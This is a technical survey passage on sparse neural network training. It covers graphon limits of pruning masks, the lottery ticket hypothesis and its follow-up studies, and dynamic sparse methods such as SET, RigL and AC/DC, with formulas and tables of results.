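Training speed and generalisation bounds both depend on the kernel, so one way to design a structured mask is to choose one whose kernel is close to the dense network's. *Pixelated Butterfly* (Dao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this with a fixed pattern borrowed from the fast Fourier transform, in which each position connects to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps away. It builds the pattern from small dense blocks, which suit graphics processors, and adds a low-rank matrix. Of the patterns compared on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from transformer layers, this combination had the kernel closest to the dense model's.

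The larger sparse Vision Transformer scored 78.6% on ImageNet, against 78.5% for the dense model, and trained twice as fast. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.2% against 89.9%, and closeness to the dense kernel cannot explain that advantage. Dao and colleagues accept that their analysis leaves out any regularising effect of sparsity. The link between kernel distance and accuracy also comes from comparing only a few patterns, so a close kernel seems a reasonable but unproven guide to a good mask.

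### Masks as graphons

Yang and Wang's theorem requires a mask that does not depend on the weights. Many methods instead prune at initialisation, meaning that they score the connections of the untrained network and keep the highest-scoring ones. SNIP scores a connection by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in its mask entry. To preserve gradient flow, GraSP multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $Hg$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. SynFlow uses no data. It multiplies the absolute weights along every path from input to output, adds up the products, and scores each weight by its contribution to the total.

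In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) proposed that each method produces a characteristic pattern as networks widen. A layer's mask can be drawn as a square picture, with a black pixel for each connection and a white pixel for each missing one. As the layer widens, the pixels shrink, and from a distance the picture looks like shades of grey. A graphon is the limit of this picture, a function $\mathcal{W}(u,v)$ between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of a connection between the neurons at positions $u$ and $v$. A random mask with 20% density becomes a uniform grey, $\mathcal{W}=0.2$.

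Individual pixels are always black or white, so convergence has to compare regions. The cut distance between two pictures is

$$\delta_\square(\mathcal{U},\mathcal{W}) = \inf_{\phi}\,\sup_{S,T}\left|\int_{S\times T}\big(\mathcal{U}-\mathcal{W}^{\phi}\big)\,du\,dv\right|.$$

For sets $S$ and $T$ of neurons in neighbouring layers, the integral is the difference between the two pictures in the number of connections between $S$ and $T$, as a share of all possible connections. The supremum takes the worst pair of sets, and the infimum takes the reordering $\phi$ of neurons that best matches the pictures, since the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

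Pham and colleagues tested random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow at widths from 100 to 2000 and sparsities of 70%, 80% and 90%, with 100 runs per setting. They sorted the neurons by number of connections, divided each mask into a grid and averaged the density in each cell. The density was uniform for random pruning, varied smoothly for SNIP and GraSP, and formed blocks with sharp edges for SynFlow. As width increased, the density patterns moved steadily closer to those at width 2000.

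That trend is suggestive but not conclusive, because the reference was the widest network tested. Sorting also produces a slight gradient even in a random mask, because neurons differ by chance in how many connections they have. At width 100 and 20% density, most have between 12 and 28. This gradient fades as width grows.

To get a kernel, Pham and colleagues replaced the mask with independent normal weights whose variance at each position is $\mathcal{W}(u,v)$. The covariance of the signal then depends on where a neuron sits:

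$$\tilde\Sigma^{(\ell)}(u;x,x') = \int_0^1 \mathcal{W}^{(\ell)}(u,v)\,\Sigma^{(\ell-1)}(v;x,x')\,dv.$$

Here $\Sigma^{(\ell-1)}$ is the covariance of the previous layer's outputs, so neurons in denser regions of the graphon receive stronger signals. In the infinite-width limit the network has a fixed kernel, the Graphon NTK, which sums the contributions of all paths through the network, each weighted by the graphons along it. With a constant graphon $c$ it reduces to $c^L$ times the dense kernel, as Yang and Wang had found. Pham and colleagues use this factor to explain why random sparse networks train slowly. It can only be part of the explanation, because rescaling removes the factor and some sparse networks still do worse than dense ones after their initial weights are corrected.

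A graphon that varies changes the relative sizes of the kernel's eigenvalues. In four-layer networks of width 1024 on handwritten digits, Pham and colleagues found that random pruning kept the spread of eigenvalues roughly constant from 50% to 95% sparsity. SNIP and SynFlow concentrated the kernel more in its few largest eigenvalues as sparsity rose, and their training loss fell faster over the first 200 steps. A network with a concentrated kernel learns a few components quickly and the rest slowly, so this faster early training may not last.

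### The proof for one hidden layer

In 2025 the graphon limit was only a hypothesis. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, proved it for a network with one hidden layer. Neuron $j$ adds up the $d$ inputs $x_i$ with weights $\theta_{ij}$ and divides by $\sqrt d$ to get $h_j$. Its output is $\sigma(h_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the non-linearity. The network then adds up the outputs of all $n$ neurons with weights $a_j$ and divides by $\sqrt n$. Only the first layer has a mask. The proof starts from the observation that many scores are products of a factor for the input, a factor for the neuron and a random factor for the connection:

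$$S_{ij}=\varphi_i\,\psi_j\,|\xi_{ij}|.$$

For SNIP, the chain rule gives this form. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mask entry is $\delta\,a_j\sigma'(h_j)\,x_i\theta_{ij}/\sqrt{nd}$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Since $\delta/\sqrt{nd}$ is the same for every connection, it does not affect the ranking.

| Method | Input factor $\varphi_i$ | Neuron factor $\psi_j$ | Random factor |
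|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | uniform random number |
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | $\lvert\theta_{ij}\rvert$ |
| SynFlow (one round) | 1 | $\lvert a_j\rvert$ | $\lvert\theta_{ij}\rvert$ |
| SNIP | $\lvert x_i\rvert$ | $\lvert a_j\sigma'(h_j)\rvert$ | $\lvert\theta_{ij}\rvert$ |
| GraSP (absolute value, very wide network) | $\lvert x_i\rvert$ | $\lvert a_j\sigma'(h_j)\rvert$ | $\lvert\theta_{ij}\rvert$ |

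The mask keeps connections whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. As the numbers of inputs and neurons grow together, the mask converges to

$$\mathcal{W}(u,v)=\mathbb{P}\big(\varphi(u)\,Q_\psi(v)\,|\xi|>\tau\big),$$

where $\varphi(u)$ and $Q_\psi(v)$ are the input and neuron factors after sorting. The proof assumes that both settle down to fixed distributions. For random and magnitude pruning both factors are 1, so every connection has the same chance of surviving and the graphon is constant. For SNIP the chance varies. With normal weights and $\tau=1$, a connection with $\varphi\psi=2$ survives 62% of the time, and one with $\varphi\psi=0.5$ about 5% of the time. Pham and colleagues computed SNIP's graphon at 20% density, and averaged masks from real runs looked the same as the computed picture from width 2000 upwards.

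The graphon leaves out some differences between pruning methods. Magnitude and random pruning have the same graphon, although magnitude pruning keeps larger weights and so preserves more of the signal.

SNIP's formula also applies to a single training example, where the label enters only through $\delta$. The mask therefore does not depend on the label, and SNIP favours large inputs whether or not they are useful. With several examples, the score becomes a sum of such products, which generally does not split into one input factor and one neuron factor.

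The approximation theorem, one of two that build on the limit, concerns functions that depend on only $k$ of the inputs. Suppose some block of the graphon, covering a fixed share of inputs and neurons, has connection probability at least $p$. A neuron in that block stays connected to all $k$ relevant inputs with probability at least $p^k$, so a wide enough layer contains a fully connected sub-network on those inputs, and a dense network of that kind can approximate any continuous function. With random pruning at 10% density and $k=5$, one neuron in 100,000 keeps all five inputs. If SNIP raises the probability to 50% in the right block, one in 32 does. The theorem holds for both methods at any fixed density, but random pruning needs a wider network in this example.

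The generalisation theorem applies a known bound for dense networks to the Graphon NTK. With $m$ training examples, the expected classification error is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt m}\Big(L\sqrt{R}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\Big),\qquad R = y^\top K_{\mathcal W}^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K_{\mathcal W}$ is the kernel matrix, $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is now the probability that the bound fails. The term $R$ is small when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Pham and colleagues argue that SNIP helps by sending more paths through informative inputs, whereas random pruning thins all paths equally. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the term was much smaller for SNIP than for random pruning at densities of 0.2 and 0.4, and about equal at 0.7 and above.

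They plotted this term, not the test error, and it is a flawed measure of pattern because it also depends on the kernel's scale. Random pruning multiplies the kernel by a constant, which enlarges the term (25-fold at density 0.2 with two hidden layers) without changing the final prediction. Unless the kernels are first rescaled to the same overall size, part of any gap comes from scale alone. According to the 2026 paper, too much concentration can also make the kernel collapse onto a few directions, which qualifies the earlier finding that concentration speeds up training.

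### How far the results reach

Graphon theory assumes that density stays constant as width grows. At 90% sparsity, a layer of width $n$ keeps $0.1n^2$ connections, and Pham and colleagues noted in 2025 that mathematicians would class such masks as dense graphs. If the density falls to zero, the ordinary limit is zero everywhere, as *An $L^p$ theory of sparse graph convergence I* (2014) notes. That theory divides by the density first, so it covers sparse graphs except those with a bounded average number of connections per node. *An $L\log L$ theory of sparse graph convergence* (2026) states that, for random graphs drawn from a graphon, the density can fall to zero only if the average number of connections per node grows without bound. Muça Cirone and colleagues needed the same condition for the kernel.

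Golubeva and colleagues widened ResNet-18, and Gao and colleagues widened their transformers, both while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed. Each doubling of the width then halves the average number of connections per neuron, which takes the network further from the regime these theorems describe.

The theorems also describe training in which the weights barely move. Yang and Wang list this as a limitation and suspect that pruning's advantages, such as better generalisation, would appear only where features develop, as in the limit behind muP. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives a more general reason to distrust the strict limit, that averaging over infinitely many incoming signals erases the fine details at each neuron. A neuron with ten connections has no such averaging. The 2026 proof extends to deeper networks only if the input factors of every layer also settle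 down, which Pham and colleagues assume.

For a fixed number of connections per neuron, Harris (2019), in *Additive function approximation in the brain*, worked out a simple case, motivated by sparsely wired brain areas such as the cerebellum. The network has $l$ inputs and one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron connects to $d$ randomly chosen inputs with random weights, and only the output weights are trained. As the hidden layer widens, the network becomes a kernel method with

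$$k(x,x')=\binom{l}{d}^{-1}\sum_{|\mathcal N|=d}k_d(x_{\mathcal N},x'_{\mathcal N}),$$

where $\mathcal N$ runs over all groups of $d$ inputs, $x_{\mathcal N}$ is the part of $x$ in that group, and $k_d$ is the kernel of a dense network on $d$ inputs.

The infinite-width limit exists, but its kernel differs from the dense kernel by more than a scale factor. If each hidden neuron has $d$ inputs, the network can learn only sums of functions that each depend on at most $d$ inputs. With $d=2$ it can learn any sum of pairwise interactions, but not the product of three inputs, however wide it becomes. This restriction helps when the target has the same form, because the number of examples needed depends far less on the total number of inputs. A second sparse hidden layer loosens the restriction, because its neurons can depend on up to $d^2$ inputs. Harris's formula does not extend to that case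 or to training the hidden weights.

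## Lottery tickets and the difficulty of training a fixed sparse network

With the right rescaling, an infinitely wide network with a random mask trains exactly like the dense one. Networks of ordinary size do worse than their dense counterparts once the mask is sparse enough. Yet pruning and retraining can often remove 90% of a dense network's weights with no loss of accuracy. Training the pruned network again from fresh random weights, with the same mask, usually gives a less accurate result, even though the mask leaves enough capacity for an accurate one.

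### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the original starting weights can make the difference. Their hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights $\theta_0$ contains a much smaller subnetwork $m\odot\theta_0$ that can train alone to at least the same test accuracy, in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its weights had won a lottery at initialisation. Their method for finding one, iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps:

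1. Give a dense network random weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values in $\theta_0$.
5. Train again with the mask fixed, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network is sparse enough.

After $n$ rounds a fraction $0.8^n$ of the weights remains, so ten rounds leave 11% and fifteen leave 3.5%.

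The original experiments used small networks. On handwritten digits, a LeNet classifier with 266,000 weights learned faster as Frankle and Carbin pruned it, until about 21% of the weights remained. At that size it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Its accuracy peaked at 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and fell back to the dense level at 3.6%. When they kept the mask with 21% of the weights but drew new random values, the network took 2.5 times as many training steps as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

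Frankle and Carbin found that the winning ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not simply start close to their final values. They conjectured that gradient descent on a dense network finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that larger networks train more easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks, but they did not test this. Other researchers later proved a different claim, the "strong" lottery ticket theorem, which states that a large enough random network contains a good subnetwork before any training.

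The procedure takes a lot of compute because it trains the network fifteen times or more. In an interview with Scallan (2026), in *Embracing empiricism*, Frankle still called it the gold standard and said faster alternatives gave lower quality, but no longer thought the problem was worth working on. *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026) uses the repeated training that active learning already requires, since active learning retrains a model from scratch each time people label more data. The method prunes once per round, and its sparse models matched dense accuracy at up to 95% sparsity. It also restores some pruned weights and fine-tunes after pruning, so the result supports only a looser version of the original hypothesis.

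### A downhill path that training misses

The method worked less well on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, at the usual learning rate of 0.1. When they raised the rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, they found winning tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights.

*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) examined the failure on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. It compared three sparse networks with the same mask. One came from gradually pruning a dense network during training. The other two were sparse from the start, one beginning with the dense network's original weights and the other with new random weights. The pruned network lost almost no accuracy at 80% sparsity and still scored 69% at 98%. The other two scored about the same as each other,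 well below the pruned network, so the original weights gave no advantage at this scale.

They then measured the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights. For starting weights $\theta_s$ and the pruned solution $\theta_e$, they computed the training loss at points along the straight line

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_s + t\,\theta_e .$$

The loss fell all the way along the straight line from the starting weights to the good solution, even when the starting weights were a fresh random draw under the mask. Training still does not find this path. A likely reason is that gradient descent follows the locally steepest direction, and the straight line need not be steep at the start. On the line from the dense starting weights, the loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch and then dropped sharply.

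The picture changes once a sparse network has finished training in the wrong place. Between the solution found from fresh weights and the pruned solution, the loss on the straight line rose as high as that of an untrained network. Evci and colleagues therefore looked for a curved path of the form

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_e + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_1 + t^2\theta_s,$$

where $\theta_s$ is now the poor solution, and they adjusted the midpoint $\theta_1$ to minimise the average loss along the curve. With $\theta_1$ confined to the mask, they found no path on which the loss fell steadily, and a more flexible cubic curve did no better. When they let all the weights be non-zero along the way, they consistently found paths with much lower loss.

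A sparse path may still exist, but the failed search shows that any such path is more complicated than the curves that suffice in dense networks. The experiment also plausibly explains why pruning works. A dense network has extra directions in which to get around an obstacle, and pruning removes them only after the network has used them. The experiment gives a reason to let the mask change during training as well.

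### Rewinding and linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a simple fix for the larger networks. They reset, or "rewound", the surviving weights to their values at an early step $k$ of dense training, rather than to their values at step 0 of training as in step 4 of the procedure.

To explain why this helps, they trained two copies of a network from the same weights but showed each copy the data in a different random order. They then measured the error $\mathcal{E}$ on the line between the two trained copies $W_1$ and $W_2$:

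$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\ \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big).$$

If this barrier is about zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected, meaning that they lie in the same valley of the loss landscape. Frankle and colleagues then called the starting point stable, allowing up to two percentage points for noise. From an unstable start, the valley the network reaches depends on the order of the data.

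| Network | Data | Accuracy lost by the subnetwork reset to step 0 | Subnetwork becomes stable after | Dense network becomes stable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0.1 points | Stable from the start | Stable from the start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% of training | 3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% | 20% |
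| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% | 16% |

The subnetworks matched the dense network's accuracy at almost exactly the rewinding points where they became stable. The smaller learning rates and gradual warm-up that Frankle and Carbin had needed also made their subnetworks stable from step 0. Randomly pruned subnetworks of the larger networks did not become stable or match the dense network's accuracy at any rewinding point.

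These results hold only within a range of sparsity. For ResNet-20, even random subnetworks matched the dense network when more than 80% of the weights remained. Between 80% and 13.4%, only subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning did, and below 13.4% neither kind did. For VGG-16 the boundaries were 16.8% and 1.2%. These ranges help to explain an early dispute. Zhuang Liu and colleagues had reported that pruned networks train well from fresh random weights, but their VGG-19 tests stopped with 20% of the weights remaining, a level at which Frankle and Carbin also found that fresh random weights worked.

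Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer, including versions whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Pruned and reset networks matched the dense ones in almost all cases up to 90% sparsity, though how much they relied on the mask versus the starting weights varied with the design.

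### Signs and magnitudes

A ticket consists of a mask and the sign and magnitude of each surviving weight. Researchers have replaced these one at a time to find out which matter.

The clearest theoretical argument for signs concerns a single neuron. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, considered the network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, which has to learn the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from a start with $|a|=|w|$. If $w$ is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, where the right answer is zero, so training shrinks its output to nothing. If $w$ is positive, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $|a|=|w|$, and the weight obeys

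$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,w(1-w^2)\ \text{ if } a=w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -c\,w(1+w^2)\ \text{ if } a=-w,$$

for a positive constant $c$. In the first case $w$ settles at 1, which is the correct answer. In the second, $a$ would have to cross zero, but $w$ shrinks at the same rate and both die out together. The neuron therefore succeeds from only one of the four sign combinations.

When the neuron has several inputs, the extra ones can keep it active while the relevant weight changes from negative to positive, and pruning can remove them afterwards. Iterative magnitude pruning then undoes the sign change by resetting the weight to its initial negative value. Learning rate rewinding, a variant that keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule, preserves the new sign. In this model, it lowers the chance of failure from three quarters to one half. The remaining failures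 come from $a$, whose sign cannot flip even with the extra inputs.

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, tested the role of signs at scale. They took masks for a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity from three methods that use information from the dense network during training. AC/DC alternates dense and sparse phases, RigL changes its mask as it goes, and STR learns thresholds below which weights become zero. They then trained each mask from the start with different parts of the learned weights. The ImageNet accuracies were:

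| Starting point | AC/DC mask | RigL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.70% |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Fresh random weights | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

The final signs recover the full accuracy, and the magnitudes add about half a point at most. Beyond the mask, the useful information in these networks is roughly one bit per surviving weight. About half of the final signs differ from the starting ones, as they would by chance, so training has to learn them. Most of the flips happen by epoch 10. This may partly explain why rewinding works for ResNet-50, since weights from a few epochs into training already have many of the right signs.

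Earlier evidence on signs conflicted. Hattie Zhou and colleagues reported in 2019 that resetting signs mattered more than resetting magnitudes, but Frankle and others found in 2020 that giving the original starting weights their learned signs worked less well than giving them their learned magnitudes too. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traces the conflict to normalisation layers. The scale parameters of these layers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so their signs carry no information, and resetting their values pushes the network out of its loss valley. Oh and colleagues modified learning rate rewinding so that each training step uses a random mixture of the current and initial normalisation parameters. The resulting mask and signs alone brought networks with any random magnitudes close to dense accuracy on several image datasets.

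Learning the signs without a dense phase is harder. Gadhikar and colleagues replaced each weight with a product of two trainable numbers, which in the one-neuron model lets $a$ move faster than $w$ and cross zero in time. With random masks at 90% sparsity, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%, about a fifth of the way to the 74.75% reached by AC/DC, which has dense phases. Gadhikar and colleagues also proved that no continuous reparameterisation lets a single-input neuron that starts with $w<0$ learn the correct sign, because $w$ must pass through zero, where both gradients vanish. The proof covers only that neuron, but it is consistent with the landscape experiments, in which the path to a better solution went through weights that the mask fixes at zero.

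### Matching the mask to a new start

A mask found for one set of starting weights usually works badly with another. One explanation is that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks trained from different starting weights may learn nearly the same solution with their neurons in a different order, so a mask made for the first network keeps the wrong connections in the second.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this by training two dense networks, A and B. They paired each neuron in A with the neuron in B whose activity it most resembled, and reordered A's mask to suit. If $P_l$ is the reordering of layer $l$, the new mask is $P_l M P_{l-1}^\top$. They then trained B from an early checkpoint under this mask. At 90% sparsity, the test accuracies were:

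| Network | Dense | A's mask, A's weights | Reordered mask, B's weights | Original mask, B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.76% | 91.15% | 89.38% | 88.68% |
| ResNet-20, four times wider, CIFAR-100 | 78.37% | 75.35% | 72.48% | 71.05% |

Reordering recovers roughly 30% of what the mask loses when it moves to new weights. The pairing of neurons is approximate, but both the pairing and the results improve as networks get wider. On ImageNet, where the pairing was poor, the reordered mask gained nearly two points at high sparsity but stayed well short of the ticket. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from imperfect pairing and how much from information that belongs to the original weights. The method needs two full dense training runs, so it is useful as an explanation rather than as a way to save compute.

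Adnan and colleagues also found that a ticket largely relearns the solution it came from. Separate training runs of the same CIFAR-10 ticket disagreed on only 3.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for the reordered masks. After correcting for the weaker signals caused by averaging two networks, they found that the ticket's solution lay in the same loss valley as the dense one. The lottery metaphor is therefore somewhat misleading, because pruning a trained network seems to record the location of a known solution, and the ticket starts close enough to return to it.

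### Tickets in a network one can read

It is hard to say what a ticket preserves in an ordinary network, because the internal features cannot be read directly. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, built a task in which the features can be read. A network with 16 or 32 hidden neurons has to detect whether all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. A neuron that detects a group has positive weights on that group's four inputs. A linear step $C_0$ mixes the inputs before they reach the network, so this pattern appears in the product $W_1C_0$ but not in the network's weight matrix $W_1$.

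They found that the places where patterns end up are often nearly right before training, for example with one of four signs wrong. Dense training completes some of these near-patterns and abandons others, mostly on neurons that already serve many groups and where the patterns would interfere. In one representative run, with a mask keeping the largest 25% of the weights, accuracy changed as follows:

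| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained weights with the mask applied | 72.5% |
| Starting weights with the mask applied, no training | 85.6% |
| Starting weights with the mask applied, after sparse training | 96.3% |

The third row is surprising because removing weights from an untrained network made it fairly accurate. Each entry of $W_1C_0$ is a sum over many weights, and removing the weights that later became small in training brings these sums closer to the right patterns. Sparse training then often rebuilt a group's pattern on a different neuron from the one the dense network had used. In this model, the ticket preserves a set of compatible approximate patterns rather than a particular wiring.

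Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute Boolean formulas. A mask that keeps a quarter of the weights is also much less sparse than those at which large networks become hard to train.

### Masks chosen before training

If a good mask depends on signs and positions that only dense training reveals, methods that choose the mask from untrained weights should struggle. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow choose it by scoring the connections of an untrained network, and they do struggle. In 2021 Frankle and others applied a sanity check that shuffles each mask at random within its layers, which keeps the number of connections per layer but changes which ones remain. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that all three methods fail this check, because the shuffled masks work as well as the originals.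 The methods seem to find little more than a good density for each layer. Gadhikar and colleagues cite several studies in which plain random masks did as well as these methods.

This is awkward for the graphon account of SNIP, because shuffling a mask within a layer makes its graphon constant at the same average density. If accuracy does not change, the graphon's shape contributed little to the final result in these image classifiers, though it may still affect the kernel or the first few hundred training steps.

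Arora and Teuscher blame the scoring. SNIP and its relatives estimate the effect of removing each weight on its own, while at high sparsity the effect depends on which others are gone. Their method, Concrete Ticket Search, looks for the whole mask at once. It trains the dense network briefly, freezes the weights and gives each weight $j$ a probability $\alpha_j$ of staying. Each search step draws a soft mask

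$$s_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}+\varepsilon_j}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise and a small $\tau$ pushes $s_j$ towards 0 or 1. Because $s_j$ varies smoothly with $\alpha_j$, gradient descent can adjust the probabilities until the sparse network's outputs resemble the dense network's at the chosen density. The final mask keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. They report these results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 1.44% of the weights left:

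| Method | Computation, in epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding | 3058 | 80.90% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.26% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 180 | 79.04% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.18% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.73% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.59% |

With 0.7% of the weights, Concrete Ticket Search reached 74.0% accuracy in 8 minutes, while rewinding reached 68.3% in 95 minutes. Its lead over SNIP and the others overstates the benefit of searching for the whole mask, because the search, like rewinding, starts from weights that have had seven and a half epochs of dense training. None of these networks is a winning ticket in the original sense, because none matches dense ResNet-20, which scores about 92%. Frankle and colleagues could not match it with fewer than 13.4% of the weights. Concrete Ticket Search does show that most of the computation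 in iterative magnitude pruning is avoidable, at least for a small network, though the new method still includes a short phase of dense training.

### Random subnetworks of pretrained language models

A result from February 2026 seems to remove the difficulty altogether. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, rewarding answers that an automatic check could confirm, mostly in mathematics. Training a random 1% of the weights matched or beat training all of them, and nearly all of 20 different random masks succeeded. They conclude that pretrained models contain many winning tickets and that almost any random draw finds one.

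This is a different claim from the lottery ticket hypothesis, despite the name. The weights outside a lottery ticket's mask are zero, whereas here they keep their pretrained values and take part in every computation, so the network stays dense. The experiment measures how few weights have to change to improve a model that already works, and it is not evidence that 1% of the weights would be enough on their own. The result is broadly consistent with the other evidence on tickets, since dense pretraining has already put the model in a good region of weight space before the mask is applied.

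Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ when they trained all the weights, $10^{-4}$ when they trained 1% of them and $10^{-3}$ when they trained 0.1%. The last two rates are 100 and 1000 times the first, which matches the inverse-density rule behind SmuPar.

They attribute the success of random masks to the small steps that this kind of reinforcement learning takes. If each step can change the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions, a random subset of weights works as long as it is large enough to cover them. In one case they estimated about 44 such directions. But results deteriorated sharply once only 0.01% of the weights could change, which in the smaller model is still about 49,000 weights. The estimate may explain why a random 1% is enough, but it is about a thousand times smaller than the number of weights at which results deteriorated.

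## Changing the connections during training

A dynamic mask, which keeps swapping some connections for others, may let a sparse network escape a poor solution where a fixed mask can trap it. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Rigging the Lottery* on a ResNet-50 that had reached a poor solution with a fixed mask. More training with the same mask did not improve it, but training with a changing mask did.

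### One cycle of dropping and growing

Decebal Mocanu and others introduced the oldest method of this kind, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET). It starts from a random mask that gives a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons about $\epsilon(n+m)$ connections, where $\epsilon$ sets the overall density. Smaller layers are therefore denser. With $\epsilon=10$, a 1000-by-1000 layer gets 20,000 connections (2% of those possible) and a 100-by-100 layer gets 2000 (20%). After each pass through the data, SET deletes a fixed fraction of the weights, choosing those closest to zero, and adds the same number of new connections in random places.

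RigL, the method in *Rigging the Lottery*, also deletes the smallest weights but uses the gradient to choose new ones. A weight held at zero still has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if the weight could move. Take a layer with four inputs and three neurons, in which six of the twelve possible weights are active:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0&-0.1&0\\0&0.05&0&-0.7\\0.4&0&0&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.3&0.01&-0.1\\-0.8&0.03&0.2&0.01\\0.02&-0.5&0.1&0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

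$G$ holds the gradients of all twelve weights. If a third of the active weights are to be replaced, both methods delete $-0.1$ and $0.05$, which leaves eight empty positions. RigL fills the two with the largest gradients, $-0.8$ in the second row and $-0.5$ in the third. SET fills two at random, so it has a 1 in 28 chance of choosing the same pair. New weights start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's output. If the gradients stay the same, a plain gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves the new weights to 0.08 and 0.05. They are then the smallest active weights in the layer, so the next cycle will delete them unless they have had time to grow.

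In their main experiments, Evci and colleagues changed the mask every 100 steps. They replaced 30% of the connections at first, gradually reduced that share, and stopped changing the mask about three quarters of the way through training. RigL computes the full gradient only when the mask changes. The extra work stays proportional to the density if the interval between changes is longer than one over the density, which is ten steps at 90% sparsity.

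### Methods with dense phases

Gradual magnitude pruning goes from a dense network to a sparse one once, in stages, while *AC/DC* (Peste, Iofinova and colleagues, 2021) alternates between sparse and dense training. On ImageNet, training is dense for the first 10 epochs (passes through the data), then switches between sparse and dense phases of five epochs each. Each sparse phase keeps only the largest weights in the whole network, and each dense phase lets the others train again. The last dense phase lasts 10 epochs and the final sparse phase 15, bringing the total to 100.

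The following results are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity. The AC/DC figures come from Peste and colleagues. The rest come from Evci and colleagues, who took the pruning results from earlier work. The operation counts are for hardware that skips every zero.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training operations, dense = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Static random mask | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Small dense network | 68.9% | 0.12 |
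| SET | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Gradual pruning | 73.9% | 0.51 |
| AC/DC | 75.0% | 0.58 |
| Gradual pruning, 1.5 times the steps | 75.2% | 0.76 |
| RigL, 5 times the steps | 75.7% | 0.52 |
| Dense network | 76.8% | 1 |

The methods with dense phases do better when every method makes the same number of passes through the data. RigL with longer training does better when every method uses the same number of operations, but on hardware that can't save time by skipping zeros, it would take about five times as long to train as the dense network. RigL also compares better on image classification than on a character-level language task, where it beat SET but did not match gradual pruning, even with extended training. At 95% sparsity, AC/DC matched or outperformed RigL trained for five times as long.

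### How many weights training has tried

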